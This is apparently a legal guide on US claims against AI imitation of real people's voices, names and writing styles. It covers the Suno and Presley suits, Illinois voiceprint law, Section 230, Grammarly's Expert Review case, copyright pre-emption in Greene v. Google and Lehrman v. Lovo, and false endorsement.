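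They allege that v6 still responds to names. Entering the name of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón produced trombone salsa with his name, including the accent mark, in the lyrics. If software had replaced the name with genre tags before generating the song, the name should not have appeared in the lyrics.

On November 25 Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss "in light of the amended complaint". The musicians had replaced the complaint that Suno attacked, so the motion was moot and the judge did not rule on whether typing a name exploits an identity. The ruling therefore does not support Houghton's reading of it as a sign that claims over name prompts are becoming a serious liability for AI companies.

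By early December Suno had asked the court to dismiss the amended complaint too. According to Vermeer (2026), in *Suno Asks Court to Dismiss Isbell and Chicks Class Action*, Suno mainly argues that the musicians signed away these rights in their recording and publishing agreements. Whether they did depends on each contract, so Suno may be right about some of the 20 plaintiffs and wrong about others. That could also make it harder for the musicians to sue as a class.

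#### The Presley estate

The holders of Elvis Presley's rights sued Suno in California federal court on November 6, combining copyright claims with one under Tennessee's ELVIS Act. *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) reports that they submitted nearly 50 recorded examples. Besides damages, they want Suno to destroy unauthorised copies, including those in its datasets. Suno replied that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names and songs. Eminem's rights owners sued separately. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports that the two groups are demanding hundreds of millions of dollars in statutory damages.

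The holders of Presley's rights have an easier case on identity than Calle, because almost everyone knows how Presley sounded. They still have to show that the voice in the examples is recognisably his, and that Suno, not just its users, made that voice available.

### Voiceprints

Under Illinois law, a person can challenge the extraction of her voice before anyone imitates it. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company, before collecting a person's biometric identifier, to tell her in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and to get her signed release. The company also may not sell or otherwise profit from the identifier.

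The Act lists voiceprints beside fingerprints and scans of face geometry but does not define them. Courts treat a voiceprint as a set of measurements, taken from speech, that can identify the speaker, and they distinguish it from an ordinary recording. A company breaks the law by taking those measurements without a release, even if it never generates any audio.

The Act has no general exception for material that anyone can see or hear. The best-known dispute over this involved Clearview AI, which collected billions of photographs from public websites and computed a faceprint from each face so that police and other customers could identify strangers. The American Civil Liberties Union sued, and in 2021 an Illinois trial judge refused to dismiss the case. The judge reasoned that Clearview was free to look at public photographs, but that computing a faceprint from one was a separate act that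 required consent. The parties settled the following year. By the same reasoning, a developer may watch a council meeting online but may not compute a speaker's voiceprint from it without consent, although the decision does not bind other courts.

A speaker embedding looks a lot like a voiceprint because developers design it to tell speakers apart. Security systems verify callers by comparing voices in the same way.

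Companies answer that their data cannot identify anyone. That defence worked for Meta in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), where a federal appeals court found that the "face signatures" Facebook computed for people without accounts could not identify them. It has so far been less successful with voices. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to end an Illinois woman's case over alleged voiceprints of Meta's Messenger users, as MediaPost reported in *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle* (2026). According to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, the judge found that the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her.

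The defence that the numbers don't distinguish one person from others suits a general speech model better than a voice clone. A model trained on a million speakers may contain no separate list of numbers for any of them. Someone who clones one person's voice from an embedding, which is such a list, can hardly make that argument.

The musicians suing Suno also rely on the Illinois Act. They point out that Suno asks customers who upload their own voices to agree to the processing of data "that may be considered biometric information". This shows that Suno knew about the issue, but not that it computed voiceprints of the singers in its training data.

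Consent defeats these claims, as it does publicity claims. In September 2026 a judge in California dismissed a voiceprint suit against Meta after finding that the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). People often give such permission when they accept an app's terms, but someone whose voice a stranger took from a meeting video has not accepted any terms.

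The planner's location is a bigger obstacle, because the Illinois Act covers only events that happen primarily and substantially in Illinois, and she lives and spoke in California. California's consumer privacy law treats biometric information as personal data, but individuals can sue under it only over certain data breaches. An Illinois planner would have a much better claim against Company A, though not against her own city, because the Act exempts government agencies.

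### The narrators' suits

In some suits, the act complained of is developing the AI itself. Book narrators and others allege that Google and Meta used their voices to build AI systems or other voice technology, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Both companies asked federal judges to dismiss the suits in late July 2026, and the requests were pending when MediaPost reported them in early August. Later that month, The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) described suits accusing nine companies of harvesting recordings without consent to train AI.

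David Greene claims that people can hear him in a finished product, which is different from alleging that a company used a voice in development. Without a recognisable output, narrators would have a stronger claim under a voiceprint statute than under the right of publicity. They would then have to show that the developer took measurements capable of identifying each speaker, not just that it copied their audiobooks.

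### Users and toolmakers

The person who publishes an imitation is usually the easiest defendant to link to the harm, but is often anonymous or has no money. Claimants therefore try to hold the company that made the tool liable.

Selling a general cloning tool is not obviously a use of anyone's identity. Its maker may never have heard of the planner, and most of its customers may clone their own voices. Ordinary tort law can make someone liable for knowingly helping another person commit a wrong, but selling a product that some buyers misuse is not enough.

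Tennessee's ELVIS Act also covers distributors of an algorithm, software or other tool whose primary purpose or function is unauthorised imitation. A downloadable model that speaks only in one singer's voice, offered without her permission, is clearly covered. A general cloning service probably is not, if most customers have the consent of the people whose voices they clone.

Much would depend on how a court identifies a tool's primary purpose. It could measure what customers use the tool for, or look at how the company designed and advertised it. A service whose advertisements promise celebrity voices would be vulnerable under either approach. Suno would argue that its primary purpose is making new songs, and most of its output probably has nothing to do with Presley. His rights holders may therefore prefer to rely on the Act's separate rule against knowingly making an unauthorised voice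 available.

### Platforms and Section 230

A site that only hosts an imitation can invoke Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This blocks most state-law claims over users' posts. But Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property", and federal appeals courts disagree about whether that phrase includes a state right of publicity.

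In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), an adult magazine publisher sued companies that provided hosting and payment services to websites, alleging that the sites had stolen its images of models. One claim was under California's right of publicity. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, read "intellectual property" in Section 230 to mean only federal intellectual property. State laws vary widely, and the court thought Congress had not meant to expose a national service to all of them. CCBill was therefore immune from the publicity claim if it met Section 230's other conditions.

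The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, took the opposite view in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). A shop's security camera had photographed Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia television presenter, and the picture was circulating online, including in a Facebook advertisement for a dating service. The court held, by two votes to one, that a state law, like a federal one, can pertain to intellectual property, so Section 230 did not bar her claim under Pennsylvania's publicity statute. The majority stressed that the case involved an advertisement and that its ruling was narrow.

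*Hepp* follows the words of the exception more closely, since Congress wrote "federal" elsewhere in the same part of the law but left it out of the exception. *CCBill* gives more weight to the purpose of the immunity. Until the Supreme Court or Congress settles the matter, a claimant's chances against a host depend partly on where she sues.

The split matters less to companies that generate imitations, because Section 230 protects a service only against liability for information from someone else. A company that helps create unlawful material is responsible for it. A Suno user may supply only a name, while Suno's software supplies the melody, the voice and usually the words, so it would be hard to call the song information provided by the user.

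### Who answers for Companies A and B

The planner should base her claim against Company A on its sale and advertising of the voice. She can use evidence of how the company made the voice to show where it came from, but a separate complaint about training would add little, especially if the company made an instant clone. Section 230 would not protect Company A, because it chose the voice and put it on sale.

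If Company A rented its cloning software from a larger firm, she has a weak claim against that firm unless it knew about her or built the tool mainly for unauthorised cloning. Her claim against a customer who narrates videos with the voice is also weak at first, but after she writes to him, he can no longer say he doesn't know whose voice it is.

Company B is responsible for using her name, no matter who built the language model behind its chatbot. The model's developer does not offer an imitation of her to anyone just by making a model that can answer in her manner when Company B instructs it to. That would change if the developer listed the chatbot in its own shop and advertised it under her name.

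The satirist is the proper defendant for the mock speech because he or she made and published it. If the planner sued the video site in a federal court in California, *CCBill* would probably defeat her publicity claim. In Pennsylvania she could rely on *Hepp*, but the site would argue that the ruling does not extend to a mock speech, which is much further from ordinary commerce than an advertisement for a dating service.

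## Judge imitations of a person's writing and manner of speech

Company B's chatbot writes answers based on transcripts of the planner's talks, without copying her voice or face. The law gives her less control over text than over sound. California's section 3344 and New York's section 51 don't list a way of writing among the attributes they protect. Copyright doesn't protect style either, only the particular words an author wrote.

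Her claim therefore depends mainly on what a company attaches to the text.

| Product | Example | Claim that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| A model that writes in someone's style without naming her | A planning assistant trained on the planner's talks | Usually none |
| A model advertised with her name | Software that promises reports "in the planner's style", using her real name | Right of publicity |
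| A chatbot that speaks as her | Company B's current product | Right of publicity, plus false endorsement if users think she takes part |
| Invented quotations presented as real | A brochure quoting advice she never gave | Defamation or false light |

### When words identify someone

California's common law protects identity in general, so a claimant can argue that her manner of expression identifies her. In the closest authority, *Carson v. Here's Johnny Portable Toilets* (1983), a federal appeals court held that a Michigan businessman had used Johnny Carson's identity. He rented out toilets under the phrase "Here's Johnny," which introduced Carson on television every night, but used neither Carson's surname nor a picture. But Carson's audience had heard that one short phrase for years, whereas a prose style consists of many small habits that few readers could list.

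Even friends find it hard to recognise someone from those habits. Before testing their chatbot, Wellyanto and colleagues ran the same game with people only. In each of ten groups of three acquaintances, one player exchanged messages with the other two and had to tell which of them was impersonating the other. The players had to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask personal questions. The guesser identified the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, a result that chance could explain. Those who guessed wrong were 72% confident on average.

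The impersonators were trying to deceive, and the test had only 30 rounds. Still, a court should be more cautious about a colleague who says that a chatbot "writes just like her" than about one who recognises a cloned voice. The players also said they relied partly on biographical facts, such as a biology student's use of biology terms. Readers may identify the subject of an unnamed text clone more easily from facts like these than from its style.

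### How closely models imitate writers

With enough of an author's work, models can imitate a literary style very well. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, including Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then judged the passages in pairs, without knowing which came from a model.

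In the first test, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, including 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style. The expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations for both closeness to the author's style and quality. The public saw no difference in style and preferred the models' writing.

For the second test, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. Expert readers now favoured the model on style, with an odds ratio of 8.16. That sounds like a preference of eight to one, but the ratio compares the odds of choosing the model with the odds of choosing the human. When every pair has exactly one winner, this squares the ordinary odds. The study's predicted chance of an expert choosing the model was 74%, so:

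(0.74 ÷ 0.26)² ≈ 8.1

The experts' real preference was therefore a little under three to one. Among the public, the predicted chance was 80%.

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. The writers in the study would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, though the $81 doesn't include turning the raw output into a publishable book. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

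Readers judging style saw a passage by the real author and chose the closer imitation. The study did not test whether anyone would have recognised the author unprompted, which a publicity claimant would have to show. The imitated authors also had large bodies of work. The costs that Chakrabarty and colleagues report imply that even the smallest collection contained about 900,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while an hour-long talk contains perhaps 12,000.

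Imitations of ordinary people from a few samples are much worse. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested models on more than 400 everyday authors and found that the models struggled to imitate them, especially in forum posts and blogs. Authorship-verification software can usually detect imitations too. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), GPT-4o's imitations did not get past established systems with any of the several kinds of prompt tested. More elaborate attacks have done better, and one study that Gupta and Ishihara review reports success rates of up to 78%. Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or 2025, so current models may well be more convincing.

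#### Imitating opinions

Company B sells advice, so its customers care more about what the planner would recommend than about her punctuation. Researchers call a model built for this purpose a digital twin. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), its task is to answer new questions as one particular person would. The study describes twins of 2,058 Americans that were about 72% accurate on individual answers, which is 88% of the score people reached when they answered the same questions again.

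A twin can score well on accuracy by giving the answer most people would give, without capturing how its subject differs from them. Those figures may therefore not show close imitation, even though they look good beside the weak correlation that Wellyanto and colleagues cite. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this pattern in personality questionnaires, where many models stayed close to the population average or to their own default answers even when their average error was low. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

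Company B's chatbot may therefore give a typical planner's advice under this planner's name. That would be a poor imitation, but it wouldn't weaken her claim over the name, and the chatbot would be more likely to attribute to her something she would never say.

### Grammarly's unwitting experts

The leading dispute over this kind of product concerns Grammarly, a writing assistant owned by the San Francisco company Superhuman. In August 2025 Grammarly launched Expert Review for customers who paid $12 a month. The software read a user's draft, picked people whose views might be relevant, and placed comments under their names beside particular passages. One comment attributed to Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist in New York, read "Sharpen the opening". Users could click for a longer suggestion "inspired" by her, then insert sample text into their drafts.

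Other comments carried the names of Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and people who had died, such as Carl Sagan. Angwin had not agreed to take part and learned of the feature from an article by Casey Newton, another journalist whose name the company had used.

Angwin sued on March 11, 2026, in federal court in New York, and wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name the feature used without consent. Her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), makes four claims: one under California's common law, one under section 3344, one under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, and one for unjust enrichment, which would make Superhuman give up money it earned at the writers' expense. She doesn't claim to own a style of editing. Her proposed class consists of people whose names appeared, so none of them would have to prove that the advice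 resembled their own. She doesn't claim defamation, false light or false endorsement either.

#### The company's response

Superhuman first let writers opt out by email. Earlier on the day Angwin sued, it announced that it was disabling the feature, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026). Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, later apologised but called the claims meritless in an interview with Nilay Patel, whose name the feature had also used (The Verge, *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*). Mehrotra said Grammarly had attributed ideas to their sources and had not impersonated anyone. Each suggestion linked to a specific work, and the panel carried notices that the company had no relationship with the experts.

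Grammarly put Angwin's name on advice that software had written. A tool that quotes one of her articles and links to it also has to name her, but the American Law Institute accepts that merely mentioning someone is not appropriation. Mehrotra conceded that it is very hard to work out from someone's published work how they edit. Patel said he would never have given the advice that appeared under his name.

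Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Whose Voice Is It Anyway* (2026) discusses when a person's identity becomes part of what a company is selling. Grammarly put scholars' names beside its writing feedback. Any software could advise a writer to "sharpen the opening", so much of the advice's appeal came from the name beside it. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that Grammarly used scholars' names to make its feedback seem more credible.

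The notices do not solve Superhuman's main problem either. As Patel pointed out, Angwin's claims are about using names commercially without consent, and a company can do that without fooling anyone. The notices would be more useful against a claim that depends on deception.

Superhuman has a better argument about which law applies. Angwin lives in New York, so the company can argue that she has no claim under California law. She answers that Superhuman built the tool in California and distributed it from there. If the court agrees with Superhuman, a nationwide class would be harder to manage, because its members could have claims under many states' laws. Mehrotra also said that hardly anyone used the feature. That would not be a defence to liability, but it could reduce what the writers recover.

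Judge John Koeltl is assigned to the case, according to Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026). No ruling on the claims had been reported by early December 2026.

People who are not well-known writers have brought similar claims. A former high school teacher in California sued the genealogy company Ancestry, alleging that it used the names and likenesses of teachers and students to promote its subscriptions. In March 2026 a federal judge found the likeness claims plausible but dismissed other parts of the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ancestry.com Trims Suit Over Teachers, Students Likeness in Ads* (2026).

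### Chatbots that speak as a real person

Grammarly described its advice as "inspired by" Angwin. A chatbot that uses someone's name and writes in the first person suggests more strongly that the person is involved. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's apps had hosted flirtatious chatbots imitating Taylor Swift, Anne Hathaway and other stars without their permission. Some insisted that they were the real person. Users had made many of the chatbots, but a Meta employee had made at least three, which Meta would find harder to blame on users. The company removed about a dozen.

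The people imitated are not always famous. In October 2024 Drew Crecente discovered a chatbot with the name and photograph of his daughter Jennifer, whom a former boyfriend had murdered in 2006. Someone had created it on Character.AI, where users make and talk to chatbot characters. The company removed it after the family complained. A family like this might have no publicity claim in a state that protects the dead only if their identity had commercial value.

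A company can do this with permission, as Rebind did with Kaag's own chatbot. Kaag recorded 30 hours of commentary on Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* for Rebind, which has a contract with him and inserts his actual words into conversations with readers. He therefore knows what the chatbot can quote him as saying.

### Words the person never said

Falsely attributing words to someone can harm them even when nobody uses the words to sell anything. In 1816 Lord Byron obtained a court order in London against a publisher who was falsely advertising poems as Byron's. The American Law Institute explains false light with a similar example, in which a magazine prints an inferior poem under a famous poet's name. The poet can have a claim even if the poem isn't bad enough to be defamatory.

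Defamation requires a false statement that damages the claimant's reputation, and the defendant must have been at fault. The Supreme Court explained in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991) that a made-up quotation can meet that test in two ways. It can attribute a false claim to the speaker, or it can make the speaker look bad simply for seeming to have said it. Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, sued over a profile that quoted him as calling himself an "intellectual gigolo". The Court held that changing someone's words does not prove knowing falsehood unless the change materially alters their meaning. Masson won the right to a trial but later lost before a jury.

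Some of Grammarly's advice could raise this problem. The Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* reports that one suggestion under Angwin's name was to add an anecdote about a fictional person, which she said could end a journalist's career. If a reader believed that Angwin had recommended this, it would clearly damage her reputation. Superhuman would answer that the notices made that belief unreasonable.

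That answer worked for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), in which a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim. ChatGPT had told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that the software could make mistakes and soon realised that the story was false. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken it as fact, and that the host had proved neither fault nor damage. A company that advertises its chatbot as a faithful version of someone will find it harder to argue that customers should not believe it.

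A false light claim requires the defendant to have spread the false impression widely, so one answer to one customer may not be enough, whereas defamation requires only one reader other than the claimant. New York doesn't recognise false light, which may partly explain why Angwin did not plead it.

### Whether the law should protect a style

Supporters of protection have two main arguments. The first is that if $81 buys a model whose imitations readers prefer to those of trained writers, publishers and readers may stop paying for the real author's next book. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, fears that knock-offs will also deprive its members of income from licensing their work for AI products. The second argument is that readers hold an author responsible for what she seems to say, so she should be able to stop others from making her seem to say things she didn't.

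The argument about control is strong, but it supports protecting names more than styles. Readers can hold Angwin responsible for a sentence only if they connect it with her, and they usually do so through her name. The Guild has asked Congress to add authors' names to the NO FAKES Act, and it did not ask for a right over style in its statement on the Grammarly case.

The argument about substitution covers unnamed imitations too, but it would also cover much ordinary writing. The 28 writers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues earned $75 for each imitation of a famous author, and it would be strange to say they had wronged anyone. Writers learn by imitating others, and a novelist who writes like Atwood may well take some of her readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that people read books while AI systems copy them. That difference raises the copyright question of whether a developer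 lawfully copied the books, but it doesn't explain why the style of the output should belong to anyone.

A style right would also need a boundary, which software can draw only roughly. Given one pair of reviews by the same author and one pair by different authors, the best tool that Gupta and Ishihara tested would rate the same author's reviews as more alike about 96% of the time. But some different authors still write alike. If a court treated every close match as an imitation, an established writer could sue strangers who had never read her.

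As a compromise, Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that developers block imitations of individual authors except for parody. They acknowledge that users can get round such blocks by rephrasing their requests. They also consider labelling the output as AI-generated, but the readers in their study didn't know which passages came from a model, so the results can't show whether a label would change what people buy.

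### Company B with and without her name

As long as the chatbot carries the planner's name, she has a good claim under section 3344 and doesn't have to prove that it writes like her. Her position is in one way stronger than Angwin's, because Grammarly offered hundreds of names within a larger product, while Company B's whole product is advice presented as hers. A notice saying that she is not involved would help Company B against a claim of false endorsement, but it would not supply the consent that the statute requires.

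She should also save the chatbot's answers. If it tells a property developer, in her name, how to backdate a permit application, she may also have a defamation claim. Company B might argue that she is a public official. If a court agreed, she would have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. That would be hard to prove if no one at the company had seen the answer. It would be easier if she had sent the company a copy and the chatbot had kept repeating the advice.

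If Company B renames the product "Planning Assistant" and changes nothing else, she probably has no publicity claim, even though she may lose just as many clients. The statute doesn't list her expertise or her way of explaining things, and customers no longer connect the advice with her.

Removing her name from the sales page might not be enough, though. An advertisement for a chatbot "trained on the woman who rezoned the harbour" could identify her to everyone in local planning, much as the markings on Motschenbacher's car identified him. The transcripts may also contain her name, so the chatbot might reveal it when a customer asks whose advice this is. She should ask it this herself and keep a record of the answer before concluding that she has no claim.

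## Separate the claim from copyright and trademark

The planner objects to Company A selling her voice, which the company obtained by copying a video. Copyright law governs the copying, and because it is federal law, it displaces state-law claims over equivalent rights (pre-emption). A complaint that focuses on the copying can therefore fail, even though a complaint about the finished voice would have survived on the same facts.

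### Who owns a recorded talk

Copyright begins when an author, or someone the author has authorized, fixes a work in a lasting form such as a manuscript or video file. Whoever films a talk usually owns the copyright in the film, and the speaker usually owns no share.

This holds even when an editor changes what someone appears to say. Cindy Lee Garcia acted briefly in what she believed was an adventure film, and the film-maker dubbed over her lines with an insult to the Prophet Muhammad. After receiving death threats, she tried to use copyright to get the film removed from YouTube. In *Garcia v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court held that she probably had no copyright in her performance, partly because the film-makers, rather than Garcia, had recorded it.

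A speaker may still own her words. If the planner wrote out her conference talk in her own time, she owns the copyright in the text and keeps it after reading the talk aloud. In *Estate of Martin Luther King, Jr. v. CBS* (1999), a federal appeals court held that King did not forfeit the copyright in "I Have a Dream" by delivering it to a large crowd. But if the planner wrote her council presentation as part of her job, the law treats the city as its author.

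The city may be unable to enforce a copyright in the council video. In *City of Inglewood v. Teixeira* (2015), a federal judge in California dismissed Inglewood's suit against a resident who had used videos of its council meetings to criticise the mayor. The judge held that state law did not let a city claim copyright in such videos.

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, the voice actors suing Lovo, were in a stronger position because they had made their recordings themselves. Lovo argued that they had given up their rights under the terms of Fiverr, the marketplace where it hired them. Those terms normally give the buyer the copyright, but a separate paragraph on voice-overs grants the buyer only "basic rights", which exclude commercials. Oetken thought this paragraph plausibly overrode the general rule, so the actors may still own their recordings.

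### Why an imitation does not infringe

Even the owner of a sound recording has no copyright claim over an independent imitation. Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act lets the owner stop others from duplicating, rearranging or remixing the recording's actual sounds, but not from making a new recording that consists entirely of an "independent fixation of other sounds", even if those sounds imitate the original. A cover band can therefore copy a hit note for note without infringing the recording, although it may need permission to use the song.

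Oetken applied the same rule to voice clones. An MP3 file made from a CD still copies the recording because any differences are too small to hear, but Lovo's software produced new sentences that merely sounded like the actors. Oetken acknowledged that a clone could conceivably generate a perfect copy of an existing recording, words included, but the actors had not alleged that. He dismissed their copyright claims over the clones and a claim that Lovo had helped its subscribers infringe.

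Section 114(b) applies directly to an audio recording of the planner's talk but not to the videos, because the Copyright Act treats a video's soundtrack as part of an audiovisual work rather than a sound recording. The result should be the same for a clone made from a video, since copyright does not protect a voice in any medium.

### When copyright law pre-empts a state claim

Section 301 of the Copyright Act pre-empts a state claim only if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

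1. Is the claim based on the kind of material that copyright covers, such as a recording, a film or a text?
2. Does state law give the claimant a right equivalent to one of the copyright owner's rights, such as the right to copy, adapt or distribute the work?

Material can fall within copyright's subject matter even if copyright does not protect it. A claimant can therefore lose her state claim and have no copyright claim to replace it. The planner runs that risk because she does not own the videos.

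To decide whether a state claim is equivalent to a copyright claim, courts ask whether it differs in nature. Requiring proof of an additional fact may not be enough. In its report on the 1976 Copyright Act, a House committee said that publicity claims would survive if they contained a different kind of element, such as an invasion of personal rights.

In *Laws v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2006), a federal appeals court held that copyright law barred Debra Laws's claims over the use of her voice and name. She had recorded "Very Special" for Elektra, and Sony obtained a licence to use a sample of it in a Jennifer Lopez song. Laws sued, partly under California's section 3344. The court held that she was really objecting to the use of the recording, which copyright covers. It also held that her claim was too similar to a copyright claim, even though section 3344 requires a commercial purpose.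 If Elektra had broken a promise to her by licensing the sample, she might have a contract claim against the label.

A California appeals court had taken a similar approach in *Fleet v. CBS* (1996), where actors sued over a film in which they appeared. They challenged only CBS's distribution of the film. Their state claim would have given them control over showing and selling it, which copyright law gives to the film's owner.

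Bette Midler avoided this problem because she sought damages only for the imitation of her voice, not for Ford's use of a song or a recording. Nancy Sinatra had sued Goodyear over a soundalike version of "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'" in tyre commercials. She argued that the song had become identified with her, but Goodyear had licensed it from the copyright owner, and she lost in 1970. Judge John Noonan wrote in *Midler* that Midler would also have lost if she had tried to stop Ford from using "Do You Want to Dance".

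The federal appeals court that covers New York also distinguishes a voice from a recording of it. In *In re Jackson* (2020), it rejected the rapper 50 Cent's publicity claim over another rapper's use of a sample from "In Da Club". Oetken quotes the decision to support the point that copyright covers the recorded work but not the recognisable sound of 50 Cent's voice in it.

### The order in *Greene v. Google*

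This distinction is at issue in David Greene's AI lawsuit against Google. He sued in a California state court in January 2026 over the male host in NotebookLM. On March 2, Google (2026) moved the case to federal court, which has exclusive authority over copyright claims. Google argued that Greene's real complaint was that it had copied his radio and podcast episodes to build a competing product.

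The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sent the case back on July 23. Judge Charles Breyer read Greene's two publicity claims as concerning Google's use of his voice, and the unjust enrichment claim as concerning the profit from that use. He read the unfair competition claim as mainly a complaint that Google had not disclosed that it built the host to imitate Greene. Breyer concluded that all four claims were about the product's output, and that any copying was only a means of producing it.

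Google relied on a statement in *Laws* that copyright law pre-empts a voice claim when a copyrighted medium contains the entire vocal performance. Breyer replied that a recording can fix a particular performance but not a voice. Greene's old episodes do not contain the new sentences spoken by Google's host. Breyer also rejected Google's attempt to limit *Midler* to human imitators.

*Midler* provides an answer if Google objects that a state publicity claim takes back the freedom to imitate recordings that Congress granted in section 114(b). That section limits what the owner of a recording can control, while the publicity claim protects the person. A company may therefore be free to imitate a recording but still have no right to sell a recognisable person's voice.

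#### Limits of the order

Breyer was deciding only whether the case belonged in federal court. Google had to show that it did, and federal judges in California resolve doubts about moving a case from state court in favour of leaving it there. A judge who considers pre-emption as an ordinary defence does not have to favour the claimant in that way.

Because Google's pre-emption argument failed on subject matter, Breyer did not consider whether Greene's rights were equivalent to those of a copyright owner. He warned in a footnote that copyright law would pre-empt Greene's unfair competition claim if Greene argued that the copying itself was unlawful. Coats reported that the state judge later overruled Google's demurrer, but that ruling does not show that the judge agreed with Breyer about pre-emption.

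### How a complaint about training can lose the case

Greene began his complaint in *Greene v. Google* (2026) by accusing Google of using "stolen copies" of his voice to develop and train NotebookLM. That wording helped Google portray the case as a copyright dispute, and the parties spent almost five months arguing over which court should hear it.

Other parts of the complaint helped Greene. In paragraph 65, he alleges that Google made the host sound like him "regardless of the precise technical means used". Even if Google proves that it never trained on his episodes, Greene can still argue that it imitated him in another way. He also says in that paragraph that ordinary listeners believed the voice was his, which is an allegation about the output.

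In December 2025, Judge Stein held that copyright law pre-empted the publisher Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claims over the training of language models, according to Sookman (2025) in *ziff davis v openai key copyright litigation ruling*. Ziff Davis could still pursue copyright claims over the models' outputs. If the planner worded her case in the same way, she would not have that alternative, because she owns neither video.

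If the book narrators suing Google and Meta object only to the copying of audiobooks for training, their state-law claims could fail on the same argument that defeated Ziff Davis's claim.

### What survived of the copyright case against Lovo

Sage's copyright claim over her original recording survived. Lovo played part of it alongside the clone of her voice at an investor event in 2020 and posted the presentation on YouTube. This was ordinary copying, and Oetken found that Fiverr's basic licence did not cover promotion of Lovo's products. Sage's claim was also in time, although she sued more than three years after Lovo first used the clip. The three-year limit runs from when the owner discovers the infringement or should have discovered it, and she had no earlier reason to suspect Lovo.

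The actors also claimed that Lovo infringed their copyright by training its software on their recordings. Pre-emption was not an obstacle because they were suing under copyright law. But they said only that Lovo had used their voices "to train Genny", its voice generator, and never explained what training involves. Oetken could not tell which of a copyright owner's rights Lovo had allegedly infringed. He dismissed the claim but allowed the actors to try again, suggesting that they use publicly available information about how AI systems work.

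They did so, and Lovo argued for dismissing the new version in September 2025 in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Lehrman and Sage defended it in October in *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Sixth Cause of Action* (2025), and Lovo replied on 31 October. No ruling on the claim had been reported by early December 2026. Lovo may also argue fair use, a copyright defence that permits some unlicensed copying. It raised that defence in a single sentence the first time, and Oetken left the question open.

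### A voice as a product or as a trademark

Lehrman and Sage also sued under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Part of that section forbids uses that are likely to confuse people about who made, sponsored or approved a product. A claim that a company caused such confusion by using someone's identity is often called false endorsement.

Oetken accepted that a voice can sometimes work as a trademark. He also rejected Lovo's argument that only celebrities can bring such claims, since a less famous person may still be known well enough for consumers to be confused. But a trademark has to identify the source of a product. Clients paid the actors for narration, including its tone and timbre, so the actors' voices were mainly the product being sold.

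Fame would not have solved that problem. Oetken compared the case with *Pirone v. MacMillan* (1990), in which the daughters of baseball player Babe Ruth sued over photographs of him in a calendar. Everyone recognised Ruth, but the photographs were part of the calendar's content and did not suggest that he or his family had produced or approved it.

Oetken justified a strict limit by imagining a new voice actor who happens to sound much like Lehrman or Sage. If the Lanham Act protected a voice even when the voice is the product, the established actor might be able to sue the newcomer for trying to earn a living, because the Act requires neither intent nor identical voices. Trademark rights can also be sold. The explorer Jacques Cousteau transferred his intellectual property to the Cousteau Society, which successfully sued his granddaughter for using his name and likeness in her business.

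The newcomer example is a good reason to limit trademark claims over voices, but it does not excuse Lovo, which allegedly copied two particular people. Courts can treat the two cases differently under a publicity claim, because the newcomer is using her own voice.

Celebrity endorsement cases are different because the advertiser uses a person's reputation to sell something else. In *Allen v. National Video* (1985), a video rental chain used a Woody Allen lookalike in an advertisement, and customers could have thought Allen approved of the chain. Oetken reasoned that stopping a company from pretending to be Allen puts little burden on people who merely look like him.

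The line is less clear for singers, who also sell their voices. Tom Waits won both a voice claim and a false endorsement claim against Frito-Lay, and the federal appeals court for California accepted that an imitation of a distinctive voice could support a false endorsement claim. But Frito-Lay had used the imitation to advertise crisps, so listeners might have thought that Waits endorsed them, whereas Lovo mainly sold the voices themselves, under invented names.

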